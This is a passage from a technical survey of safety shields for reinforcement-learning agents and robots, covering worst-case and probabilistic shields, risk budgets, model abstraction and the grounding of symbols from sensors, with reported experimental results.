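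If the ranking includes every action, the shield always executes the highest-ranked permitted one, just as a masked Q-learner takes its highest-valued permitted action when it isn't exploring. A full ranking therefore makes a post-posed shield behave much like a pre-emptive one. It also avoids the problem with replacements that follow the agent's Q-values, because the ranking is part of the agent's own action and the shield's response to a given ranking never changes.

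### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks.

| Task | Safety rule | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid: visit coloured regions in order | no crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | tabular Q-learning | the agent with a shield and three ranked actions learned faster than an unshielded agent with large penalties, which never reached the maximum reward |
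| 15-by-9 grid: visit two regions while an opponent circles the centre | no crashes into walls or the opponent | tabular Q-learning | only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path |
| Driving clockwise round a block | no crashes into walls | DQN | the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | DQN that sees only screen images | no violations with the shield, and no change in performance |
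| Water tank | the tank rule | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | all agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 grid and 2 seconds for the driving task. These times were short partly because the models were small. In the driving task, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from images while the shield read oxygen, depth and divers directly from the game's simulator, an advantage that a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

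The 15-by-9 grid gives the clearest evidence for ranking. With a single proposal, or with penalties for unsafe proposals, the agent settled on a longer path than necessary. In contrast, penalties helped in the quadrotor results of Krasowski and colleagues. The two studies differ in task and learning algorithm, so neither supports a general rule about penalties. The grid-world comparisons vary the ranking and the penalties but do not compare pre-emptive and post-posed shields.

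### Newer demonstrations and tools

In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues published a delivery-drone demonstration that used a pre-emptive shield and masked PPO with its default settings. They averaged the results over five runs of about 120,000 steps. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, so the shield's advantage was during training.

In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that connects their synthesis tool Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. Before that, users had to extract the shield from Tempest's output and connect it with their own code. With TempestPy, they supply a model, a safety property and a limit on acceptable risk. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then adds the shield to the environment through a software wrapper.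 The wrapper for pre-emptive shields passes the algorithm a list of true-or-false values, one per action, while the wrapper for post-posed shields replaces unsafe actions. Users still have to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, except in the library's own grid worlds, for which it generates the model automatically.

Pranger and Könighofer discuss both positions but test only pre-emptive shields. They note that a pre-emptive shield needs an algorithm that supports action masking, while a post-posed one works with any algorithm but may bias the learning signal when it corrects an action. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield allowed for any move the adversary might make. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and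 kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it well and were caught throughout training.

The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and in it replacing unsafe actions did better on average than masking them. That average provides little evidence about the shields described here, which mostly choose from a short list of discrete actions, because it included continuous tasks, where masking relied on the restrictive box formula. For discrete actions, they found that masking was easy to implement and performed well.

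### When shielding speeds learning and when it slows it

A shield saves the most time when avoiding danger is the hard part of the task, as it was for the delivery drone. It also helps more when rewards are rare, because an agent that doesn't keep crashing has more chances to find them. Oh and colleagues found that the time saved depended on the task when they trained a simulated car. In one task, the car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, and unfiltered exploration often led to the wall. A filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely made learning substantially faster. In the other task, the car drove to a fixed goal past four pillars. A direct route often avoided the pillars, and the same filter saved little time. The filter prevented every violation in both tasks, over five random seeds.

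Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can also slow learning. Unsafe states may contain information that helps the agent generalise, and a restrictive shield can keep it from ever discovering good policies. In their demonstration with a drone flying in wind, the agent took a longer route and earned a lower final reward under the shield that forbade all risk.

Another drawback of post-posed shields is that replacing an action changes which actions the agent gets to try. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the effect depends on the replacement method. A fixed emergency action appears far too often in the training data. Random safe replacements encourage exploration but make it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned. Moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one concentrates experience at the edge of the safe set. On the quadrotor, this last method often left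 the agent with few safe actions at the next step, and with hardly any after a few unsafe proposals in a row.

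## What can a shield promise when some risk is unavoidable?

The shields described so far rule out every violation the model allows, however improbable. Könighofer and colleagues note that sensors and motors rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. Suppose a robot's gripper drops one pan in ten thousand. In the safety game, the environment chooses the outcome, so the shield must allow for a drop on every lift and forbids the robot to lift pans at all. If a drone's motor can cut out at any moment, the drone loses the game from every position in the air, and no shield exists for a flight that has already begun. Leaving the failure out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee then doesn't cover it. A probabilistic shield includes failures and their probabilities in the model, and blocks an action only if the risk is too high.

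### Risk within a horizon

Könighofer and colleagues define a safe action using a risk limit ε and a horizon h. An action is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of taking it is at most ε, assuming the agent makes the safest available choice at every later step.

Write v_h(s) for the least achievable risk from state s with h steps to go, and r_h(s, a) for the risk if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Then:

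- v_h(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, for every h
- v₀(s) = 0 for every other state
- r_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v_{h−1}(s′), summed over the possible next states s′
- v_h(s) = min r_h(s, a) over the available actions, if s is not unsafe

The shield permits action a in state s if r_h(s, a) ≤ ε. The computation of r_h starts from zero steps and works up to h, in time linear in the number of states, actions and steps. It resembles the backward iteration for the safety game, but averages over outcomes instead of taking the worst one.

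The horizon is necessary because small risks add up. A fault with probability 0.001 per step has a 0.095 probability of occurring within 100 steps, 0.63 within 1,000, and almost 1 within 10,000. With no horizon, a shield for such a system would be nearly as strict as a worst-case shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in the model's probabilities accumulate as the horizon grows.

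A shield whose horizon is too short can miss the danger. In one experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent at a crossroads chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a deferred risk, then follows that road for 100 steps. The shield's risk limit was 5%, but with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the chance was zero, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a task of visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. In the other three environments, the horizon had little effect on safety.

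### Four chances to do harm

Even with a long enough horizon, ε does not limit the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an example where an agent chooses between two actions at each of four steps. Action A is harmless, while action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next step. The total probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps must not exceed 0.1.

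Suppose the agent has taken B once without harm. By the definition above, the shield should permit B again, because the agent could take A from then on, making the least achievable risk after B exactly 0.1. The same calculation holds at every step, so an agent may take B four times. Its probability of avoiding harm is then 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so its total risk is about 0.34, more than three times the limit.

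| Design | When it permits B | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate each step afresh | at every step | 0.344 |
| Count risks already taken | once | 0.1 |
| Forbid B outright | never | 0 |

Könighofer and colleagues choose to evaluate each step afresh. Forbidding B outright works here because A is always available, but in general this approach can block every action in a state even when safe policies exist. Counting past risks satisfies the rule, but they object that it restricts the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. They add that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

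The objection has some force for a single run, since the next lift is no more dangerous just because the pan didn't fall a minute ago. It is weaker for anyone responsible for many runs. If a thousand robots each take B at every step, about 344 of them will cause harm, which breaks a manufacturer's promise of at most 100.

Jansen and colleagues' original probabilistic shield had the same limitation, and they acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate the rule with high probability. Their shield set its limit relative to the safest action. It permitted an action if δ times that action's risk was no greater than the safest action's risk, for a δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an agent whose safest option carries a risk of 0.02 may take actions with a risk of up to 0.04. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent always has at least one action available. But if the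 safest action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky action, and the shield becomes as strict as a worst-case one.

In Pac-Man, the shield helped less in larger mazes with more ghosts. It raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in the smallest maze, which had one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. Its success rate was 16% with no shield, 31% when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% when the shield covered eight. Covering more than eight made little difference.

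### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues' drone demonstration shows how much difference a small allowance can make. The drone had to deliver a package in a grid world without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind pushed the drone that way with probability 5%. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with pre-emptive shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

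Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0, which could take no risk. The agents' routes may explain the difference. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. The agents with non-zero limits also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, while the agent with ε = 0 flew all the way round them.

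The probability of gusts helps to explain the difference. If a single gust can push the drone into a wall, the risk is at least 0.05, which exceeds the limit of 0.03. A crash that takes two gusts in a row has a probability of 0.0025. The 0.03 shield permits that risk, while the zero-risk shield forbids it as it would a certain crash. The 0.03 shield evaluates each step separately, so ε = 0.03 doesn't mean that at most 3% of flights end in a crash.

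### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield cannot always enforce a limit on total risk and otherwise leave the agent alone. Worst-case shields achieve the equivalent for a limit of zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, however, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that there are models where no shield can do both, even if it remembers everything that has happened in the run.

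The proof uses a model with five states. We can picture it as a robot that starts its errand in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In each room it has one harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one room, whichever room it is, has an acceptable risk of 0.5, but a policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 1.

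If the robot is in room 1 and proposes the harmful action, blocking it interferes with an acceptable policy. Permitting it is safe only if the shield would block the harmful action in room 2, which would interfere with the other acceptable policy. The shield would need information about what the agent would have done in the other room, and the current run doesn't contain it.

Heck and colleagues therefore define shields that assume how the agent would have acted on the branches that didn't occur. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. At each step it calculates how much the chosen action raises the least achievable risk, multiplies this by the probability of the path so far, and adds the result to a running total. It permits risky actions until the total would exceed the limit minus the least achievable risk at the start. The *pessimistic* shield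 assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible, and permits a risky action only after the agent has been careful enough on the current path to make up for that.

In the four-step example, the optimistic shield allows B at the first step, which adds 0.1 to the total and uses up the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst possible total, 0.344, and requires the agent to bring it down to 0.1. Each A lowers this total. After three of them, the worst remaining possibility is a single B, so the shield allows B only at the last step.

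In the two-room example, the optimistic shield permits the harmful action in both rooms, so the total risk can reach 1. The pessimistic shield blocks it in both. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy but may let the risk exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit but may block acceptable policies.

*Saturated* shields fall between these extremes. They keep the limit, but permitting any additional policy would break it. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the harmful action only in room 1 and another only in room 2. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they build towards one by permitting only the safest actions at first, then going through a log of the agent's choices. They add each choice if the worst policy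 the enlarged shield permits still keeps the limit. The order matters because adding an unimportant choice early can use up the allowed risk and prevent a more useful one from being added later.

The shield can also grow while the agent runs, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could permit the harmful action in whichever room the robot started in, 1 or 2, and the total risk would again be 1.

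### What the overall limit costs

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on three grid worlds and a power-management task, with a reward-seeking, a cautious and a random agent. In the smaller of two drone-delivery worlds, the reward-seeking agent crashed with probability 0.24 without a shield. Under a limit of 0.2, a shield built from logs reduced the crash probability to exactly 0.2 and permitted 66% of the agent's choices, while a worst-case shield permitted 21%. A shield that evaluated each step separately permitted every choice and left the probability at 0.24.

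The new shields did not always do better. With the random agent, in the same world and under the same limit, the step-by-step shield permitted 84% of choices and happened to keep the risk at 0.05. The shield built from logs permitted only 72%, no more than the worst-case shield. A random agent rarely repeats a path, which may be why its logs helped so little. A simpler version that ignored the history permitted 81%.

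Shields that learn from logs or during use also need more memory and data. In these tests they used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with at most about 10 for a worst-case shield. The slowest shield handled 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for most household decisions. In most cases, a shield built from logs was close to its most permissive form after 40,000 construction steps.

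Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep an overall limit in another way, by making the agent plan its risks. Each state carries a budget b, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. Along with an action, the agent chooses a budget for every state that might come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current one:

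Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b(s).

A state's budget can't be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, it reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.1, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the whole budget. The other outcome is left with a budget of 0, so the agent must take A from then on. If it takes A, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

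In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows where it will start. It can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This division provides the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof, so the two results are compatible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits keeps the limit over a run of any length, if the policy depends only on the current state and budget. If the least achievable risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that keep the limit. Because their guarantee has no horizon, stopping the recursion for v after a fixed number of steps would underestimate the risk, so they use a variant that also computes an upper bound.

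However, the agent has more to learn, because it chooses budgets as well as actions. In tests on grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a Pac-Man game, the shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It learned much more slowly when the most direct route led through lava and it had to find a safe way around. It still outperformed two common methods for constrained learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, neither of which earned a good reward in every task. The method requires knowing the transition probabilities that affect safety. *ProSh* replaces them with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy.

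### Computing the shield on the way

All these calculations take a lot of computing time when there are many states, and most runs visit only a few of them. In their 2022 work on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues compute risks only for decisions the agent is about to face. This suits robots that don't make a choice at every step. For example, a robot moving down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can compute the risks of the next decision on the way.

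When the robot sets off, the shield builds a small model of every situation the robot could face at its next decision point, including everywhere that people or other robots might be by then. It extends the model h steps further, computes the lowest achievable risk of each option and blocks those that are too dangerous. If another robot makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can update its results without starting again.

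Könighofer and colleagues tested this on two-player Snake, where the decision points are crossings. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. With a horizon of 15, a simple Q-learning agent that kept its shield won 96 of 100 games, while one that had neither trained nor played with a shield won 54.

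Computation time has no upper limit, so the robot must be able to wait safely if it arrives before the result is ready. That is reasonable for a robot at a doorway but not for a drone in a gust. The method probably won't work if every step is a decision, because there is no travel time in which to compute. The guarantee also extends only to the horizon, which Könighofer and colleagues recommend making longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

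### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far we have assumed the model's probabilities are exact, but in practice they are usually estimated from data. Suppose action B caused harm in 10 of 100 trials. The best estimate of its risk is 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. If the limit is 0.1, a shield that uses the estimate permits B, although the true risk may be nearly twice as high.

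*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the budget method to this case. It gives every transition a confidence interval and assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. The weighted average of the next budgets must stay within the current budget under those probabilities. For B, the worst-case probability of harm is about 0.176. With a budget of 0.1, the agent can no longer take B with certainty, but it can take B with a probability of up to about 0.57, since 0.57 × 0.176 ≈ 0.1. If 1,000 trials gave the same proportion of harm, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 0.12, and the agent could take B with a probability of up to about 0.83.

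The paper proves that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit. Under further conditions, the best permitted policy comes close to the best safe one as more data is collected. The whole guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments. Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, because a robot that hasn't fallen in a thousand trials could still fall in the next. So the designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

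The experiments covered two variants each of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. The shield that relied on best estimates often missed that level at small and moderate sample sizes, although it frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields were cautious when data were scarce, and in one Pac-Man variant no shield met the limit when there were too few samples. With more data, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a limit of a few per cent, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements are.

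Collecting the data is also difficult. The method sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. This is harmless in a simulator, but a household robot estimating its risk of dropping a pan would have to actually drop pans many times.

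## What must the shield's model of the world contain, and how are its symbols tied to a physical robot?

A worst-case shield doesn't need transition probabilities, so nobody has to drop pans to build one. It does need a complete account of what can happen. Alshiekh and colleagues define this requirement over whole runs, but if the model is a finite set of states with arrows between them, a designer can check it one step at a time. Let f assign each real state to a state of the model. Then, for all real states s and s′ and every action a:

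if P(s′ | s, a) > 0, the model must contain an arrow labelled a from f(s) to f(s′).

The model must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include transitions that never do.

### Missing arrows and merged states

Consider a robot in a hallway of three cells, with a staircase after cell 3. It can stop or roll forward, and it must never reach the stairs. Rolling forward normally moves it one cell, but on a wet floor it can slide two. The shield's decisions depend on which model the designer gives it:

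| Model | Forward from cell 1 | Forward from cell 2 | Forward from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the slide | permitted | blocked | blocked |
| Leaves out the slide | permitted | permitted | blocked |
| Includes the slide but merges cells 1 and 2 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The second shield lets the robot roll forward from cell 2, which may put it on the stairs if the floor is wet. The proof that this shield keeps the robot off the stairs is correct, but it assumes that the floor is always dry.

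The third model meets the requirement, so its shield is safe. However, an arrow from the merged state must cover every possible outcome from either cell, and from cell 2 the robot can slide to the stairs. The shield therefore also blocks the move from cell 1, even though its worst outcome is cell 3, so a robot that starts in cell 1 never leaves it. Users will notice this on the first day, but they may not notice that a model omits the slide until the floor is mopped.

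### From continuous motion to cells

A safety game needs a finite number of states, but a real robot has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of equal cells. Their running example is a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion, with the ball's height and velocity as the state. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3% to 15% of the ball's speed.

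The model has an arrow from cell C to cell C′ under action a if some state in C can lead to some state in C′. This definition automatically satisfies the abstraction requirement. A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. The backward iteration then runs on cells instead of states. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the ball.

Finding the arrows is hard because each cell contains infinitely many states, and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, no algorithm can decide in general whether one cell can reach another. Brorholt and colleagues therefore place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate the system from each point for one time period, and record where it ends up. With n = 4 and two dimensions, there are 16 starting points per cell and action. If the simulator is accurate,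 sampling never adds a false arrow, but it can miss a real one, as in the dry-floor model. They compared this method with the tool JuliaReach, which computes a region certain to contain every possible successor and so can add false arrows but never misses a real one.

With 900,000 cells and n = 2, the sampled shield let a randomly acting agent reach an unsafe state. With n = 4 or more, a million test episodes produced no violation. On a finer grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling with n = 4 took 19 minutes and JuliaReach took 41 hours, though only the JuliaReach shield was safe by construction. When the researchers doubled JuliaReach's time step to save computation, it ran for more than 24 hours and then marked the ball's starting state as unsafe.

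Their results for an industrial voltage converter show that a shield can pass all its tests even when its model is missing arrows. On a coarse grid with n = 2, they obtained a shield that did so. Raising n to 3 or 4 on the same grid revealed arrows the first model had missed. These made the starting state losing, so no shield existed on that grid. A finer grid solved the problem.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a tool that accepts a wide range of hybrid models. The user must choose which variables to omit from the grid, and the tool fixes each omitted variable at its initial value. This is harmless for a running total of costs. It would be dangerous for the weight of a robot's load if the load affects the stopping distance, because the model would contain only the transitions of an unloaded robot.

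The other choice is what to do when the system leaves the grid. By default, the tool reports an error. The user can instead count everything outside the grid as unsafe, and the resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Counting the outside as safe gives a more permissive shield, but the guarantee holds only while the system stays inside the grid.

### Rules that contain numbers

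A designer can also write numerical comparisons into the rule. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* replaces each comparison with a true-or-false proposition and adds a formula that records which combinations of truth values are possible. In its running example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system responds with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x.

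The comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x become three propositions, but they aren't independent. If x is below 10 and y is at most x, then y can't be above 9. The method sorts the infinitely many values of x into three classes (10 or more, exactly 9, and 8 or less) according to which combinations of truth values the system can then produce. This gives a finite game that an ordinary LTL tool can solve, and the shield converts the solution back into numbers. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the controller outputs 11. One part of the rule requires y > 9 and the other requires y ≤ 10, so the shield outputs 10, the only value allowed.

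In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) extend this to robots by writing the equations of motion into the rule. In their simplest example, a robot at position x on a line takes a step a to reach x + a, and it must never go below zero. They sketch the rule as "if x < 1, then a must not be less than −1" and call it highly simplified. This rule would let a robot at 0.5 take a step of −0.8 and end up at −0.3. The equation of motion gives the exact condition, a ≥ −x. Under that condition, a shield that picks the nearest permitted action would change −0.8 to −0.5.

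Before deployment, Kim and colleagues check that at least one permitted action exists for every combination of sensor readings and shield memory. For rules that look several steps ahead, they assume that the safety-relevant part of the robot's motion is known and deterministic. Their test robot navigates without a map, using distances from lidar, a laser range-finder. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) also states its rules in terms of lidar distances and the robot's position and orientation, so the rules don't depend on what a vision model recognises. This works well for collisions, but distance readings don't identify objects such as cups.

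### Skills as single actions

For rules about cups and ovens, one step of the game is usually a whole skill, such as picking up a cup. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that combine learned models with symbolic planning, sets out the standard way to model skills. Each has preconditions, a set of facts it adds (Add) and a set of facts it deletes (Del). If s is the set of facts that are true beforehand, the set afterwards is

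(s ∖ Del) ∪ Add.

Picking up the cup might require on(cup, table), near(cup) and hand_empty. It adds holding(cup) and deletes on(cup, table) and hand_empty. All other facts stay the same.

This is enough for a planner, but a shield needs more, because the model lists only the intended result. The gripper may miss the cup and leave it in place, or knock it to the floor. To meet the abstraction requirement, the model needs an arrow for each of these outcomes. Quartey points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, failed or ran out of time, so the fact that it stopped doesn't show which outcome occurred.

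Skills also vary in duration. If each skill counts as one step, "next" in a formula means "after the next skill", whether that takes two seconds or two minutes. Enforcing a rule such as "the stove is off within ten minutes" therefore requires a model that includes the range of times each skill can take.

### From a camera image to a truth value

Grounding connects a proposition to something the robot can sense. In Quartey's account, a grounded predicate is a true-or-false function of the physical state, and the robot has to estimate its value from sensor data. For example, the robot might estimate whether "the cup is on the table" is true as follows.

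First, a vision model finds the cup and the table in an image and marks the pixels that belong to each. A depth camera also gives the distance D to the surface at each pixel (u, v). Two equations turn a pixel into a point on the robot's map:

- p_C = D · K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ
- p_W = R · p_C + t

K describes the camera's optics, and p_C is the point's position relative to the camera. R and t are the camera's orientation and position in the room, which convert p_C to the map position p_W. Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the floor and points horizontally, with a focal length of 500 pixels. A pixel on the cup is 100 pixels below the centre of the image, at a depth of 2 metres. That point on the cup is 2 × 100/500 = 0.4 metres below the camera, or 0.8 metres above the floor.

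The robot combines such points from several views, so it must decide whether two detections show the same cup. Finally, a geometric test produces the truth value. It might return "true" if the cup's lowest point is within 2 centimetres of the tabletop's height and its centre lies within the table's outline. It would also return "true" for a cup that the gripper is holding 1 centimetre above the table. Quartey notes that relations such as support may need information about contact or shape as well as position.

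Symbolic planners usually treat any fact that isn't on their list of known facts as false. Quartey notes that this is convenient for search but warns that failing to detect an object doesn't show it is absent. Under the rule "don't wipe the table while a cup is on it", if the vision model missed a cup hidden behind a cereal box, the shield would treat the cup as absent and permit wiping. The safety proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the labels are true.

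### Simulators, scene graphs and open vocabularies

A simulator already stores the cup's position, so the shield can look up the truth value, which is correct for the simulated world. A physical robot needs its own representation, such as a semantic scene graph. This graph stores each object as a node with an identity, a position and a size, and relations such as "on" as links between nodes. RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots that follow plans from language models, takes its propositions from such a graph. The shield can again look up the truth value, but the value is only as recent as the graph's last update, and the graph may not contain the object that a rule mentions.

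LIMP, a system by Quartey and colleagues, instead builds a map for each instruction. In one test, the robot is instructed to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy. A language model translates the instruction into an LTL formula with the predicates near, pick and release. Each predicate applies to an object description, which may include spatial relations. Two vision models then look for every toy, whiteboard and robot in images the robot took earlier, and LIMP places the matches on a three-dimensional map. It checks each match against the relations in the description, using eight comparisons such as "is next to" and "is in front of", and discards those that fail. The remaining matches form the referent map, which gives the location of each object in the instruction.

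In LIMP, the robot evaluates near(whiteboard) by checking whether it is within a set distance of the whiteboard's place on the map. Objects to be avoided become regions that the path planner treats as obstacles. LIMP makes its own plan from the formula rather than checking another program's actions, so it isn't a shield. But a shield would need the same information to evaluate rules about objects that nobody listed in advance.

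Quartey reports testing LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. On the 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with requirements about order, LIMP produced a plan that met every constraint in 79% of cases. The rate was 38% for each of two comparison systems, in which a language model listed subgoals or wrote code. All three systems used the same language model and spatial grounding module, so the difference came mainly from how they represented instructions and planned from them. On 25 instructions with implicit details, such as a request for something a fruit lover would like, LIMP's rate was 76% and the subgoal system's was 96%.

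Vision-model misclassifications were the main source of error in LIMP's grounding module. Users can inspect the referent map but cannot correct it interactively. LIMP also evaluates "left of" and "in front of" from the origin of the map's coordinates, so a person facing the other way could mean the opposite side.

LIMP also assumes that the mapped environment doesn't change, which is no longer true once the robot moves something. In Quartey's example, a robot takes a ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. If the next instruction refers to the ball, the robot uses the old map and goes back to the table. A later system, REALM, predicts the ball's new position from the plan and then uses images to update the scene around it. Its study used simulated manipulation and computer-generated images of the results, so it doesn't show that the updated map would match the world after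 a physical robot had acted.

### When to read the value

Whether a formula is true also depends on when the robot reads the formula's propositions. Tumova and colleagues describe three common ways to turn a robot's path into a trace: recording the labels whenever one changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell, or at fixed time intervals. One of their formulas, G(kitchen → X room), requires the robot to go to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. Suppose the robot spends ten seconds in the kitchen and then enters the meeting room. If it records only changes, the trace is {kitchen}, {room}, which satisfies the formula. If it records a label every second, the trace contains ten kitchen labels in a row, and the second one violates the formula.

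Sampling at fixed intervals can also miss short events. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second crosses a 20-centimetre strip of forbidden floor in 0.4 seconds, so readings taken once a second may miss the crossing.

Violations can go unnoticed for longer when the robot acts through skills. Suppose the gloves must be on whenever the oven is open, G(oven_open → gloves_on), and a skill called "check the roast" opens the oven, looks inside and closes it again. If the robot reads its propositions only before and after the skill, *oven_open* is false both times, so no violation is recorded even if the robot used bare grippers. The guarantee of Brorholt and colleagues has the same limit, because they define a safe run by its states at decision times. To catch such violations, a designer can split the skill into smaller ones, read the propositions while it runs, or add a proposition that becomes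 true when the oven opens without gloves and stays true.

A shield that checks a skill before it starts can only predict the skill's effects. Quartey stresses that a prediction isn't evidence that the action succeeded. Suppose the robot tries to put a cup on the table and drops it. If the shield records the predicted on(cup, table) as a fact, it may then permit the robot to pour tea when there is no cup on the table. So the robot has to check whether the proposition is true after the skill ends.

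### Keeping track of several possible states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* drops the assumption, made so far, that the current state of the model is known. Its shield tracks the set B of all states the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation z, the new set contains every state that a can lead to from some state in B and that can produce z. The shield permits an action only if, for every observation that might follow, a single policy can keep the agent safe whichever state in the new set the system is in.

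The paper gives the example of switching on a light, which is usually harmless but dangerous if there is a gas leak. If the set of possible current states includes both "leak" and "no leak", the shield blocks the switch, however unlikely the leak is. Once a sensor reading rules out the leak, the shield permits it. The number of possible sets can be a problem, since a model with 20 states has about a million.

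The paper also proves how accurate the model's transitions must be. For a rule that only forbids bad states, the model may contain extra transitions but must include every real one, as in the abstraction requirement. If the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Otherwise the shield could let the agent enter a dead end because the model includes an exit that doesn't exist. Both theorems assume that the designer knows the observation model, which specifies the readings each state can produce.

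In the paper's experiments, giving the agent the set of possible states wasn't enough to keep it safe without a shield. The set summarises what has happened so far but doesn't show where an action might lead.

### Looking ahead in an emulator

When nobody can write down a model, a shield can sometimes run the environment itself. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari 2600 games, whose rules are hidden inside an emulator. At each step, the shield uses the emulator to try every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. It labels each outcome as safe or unsafe based on the number of lives, the rewards and the images on the screen. It then chooses the action the agent rates highest among those whose continuations are all safe. In *Freeway*, for example, the shield blocks "up" when that move could take the player's character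 into a car.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and tested six trained agents without a shield. All six violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and random play satisfied those more than half the time. Some agents avoided dying but broke simple rules such as staying within bounds. With the shield, every agent satisfied all the properties that required no planning and some harder ones that the unshielded agents had satisfied in most runs.

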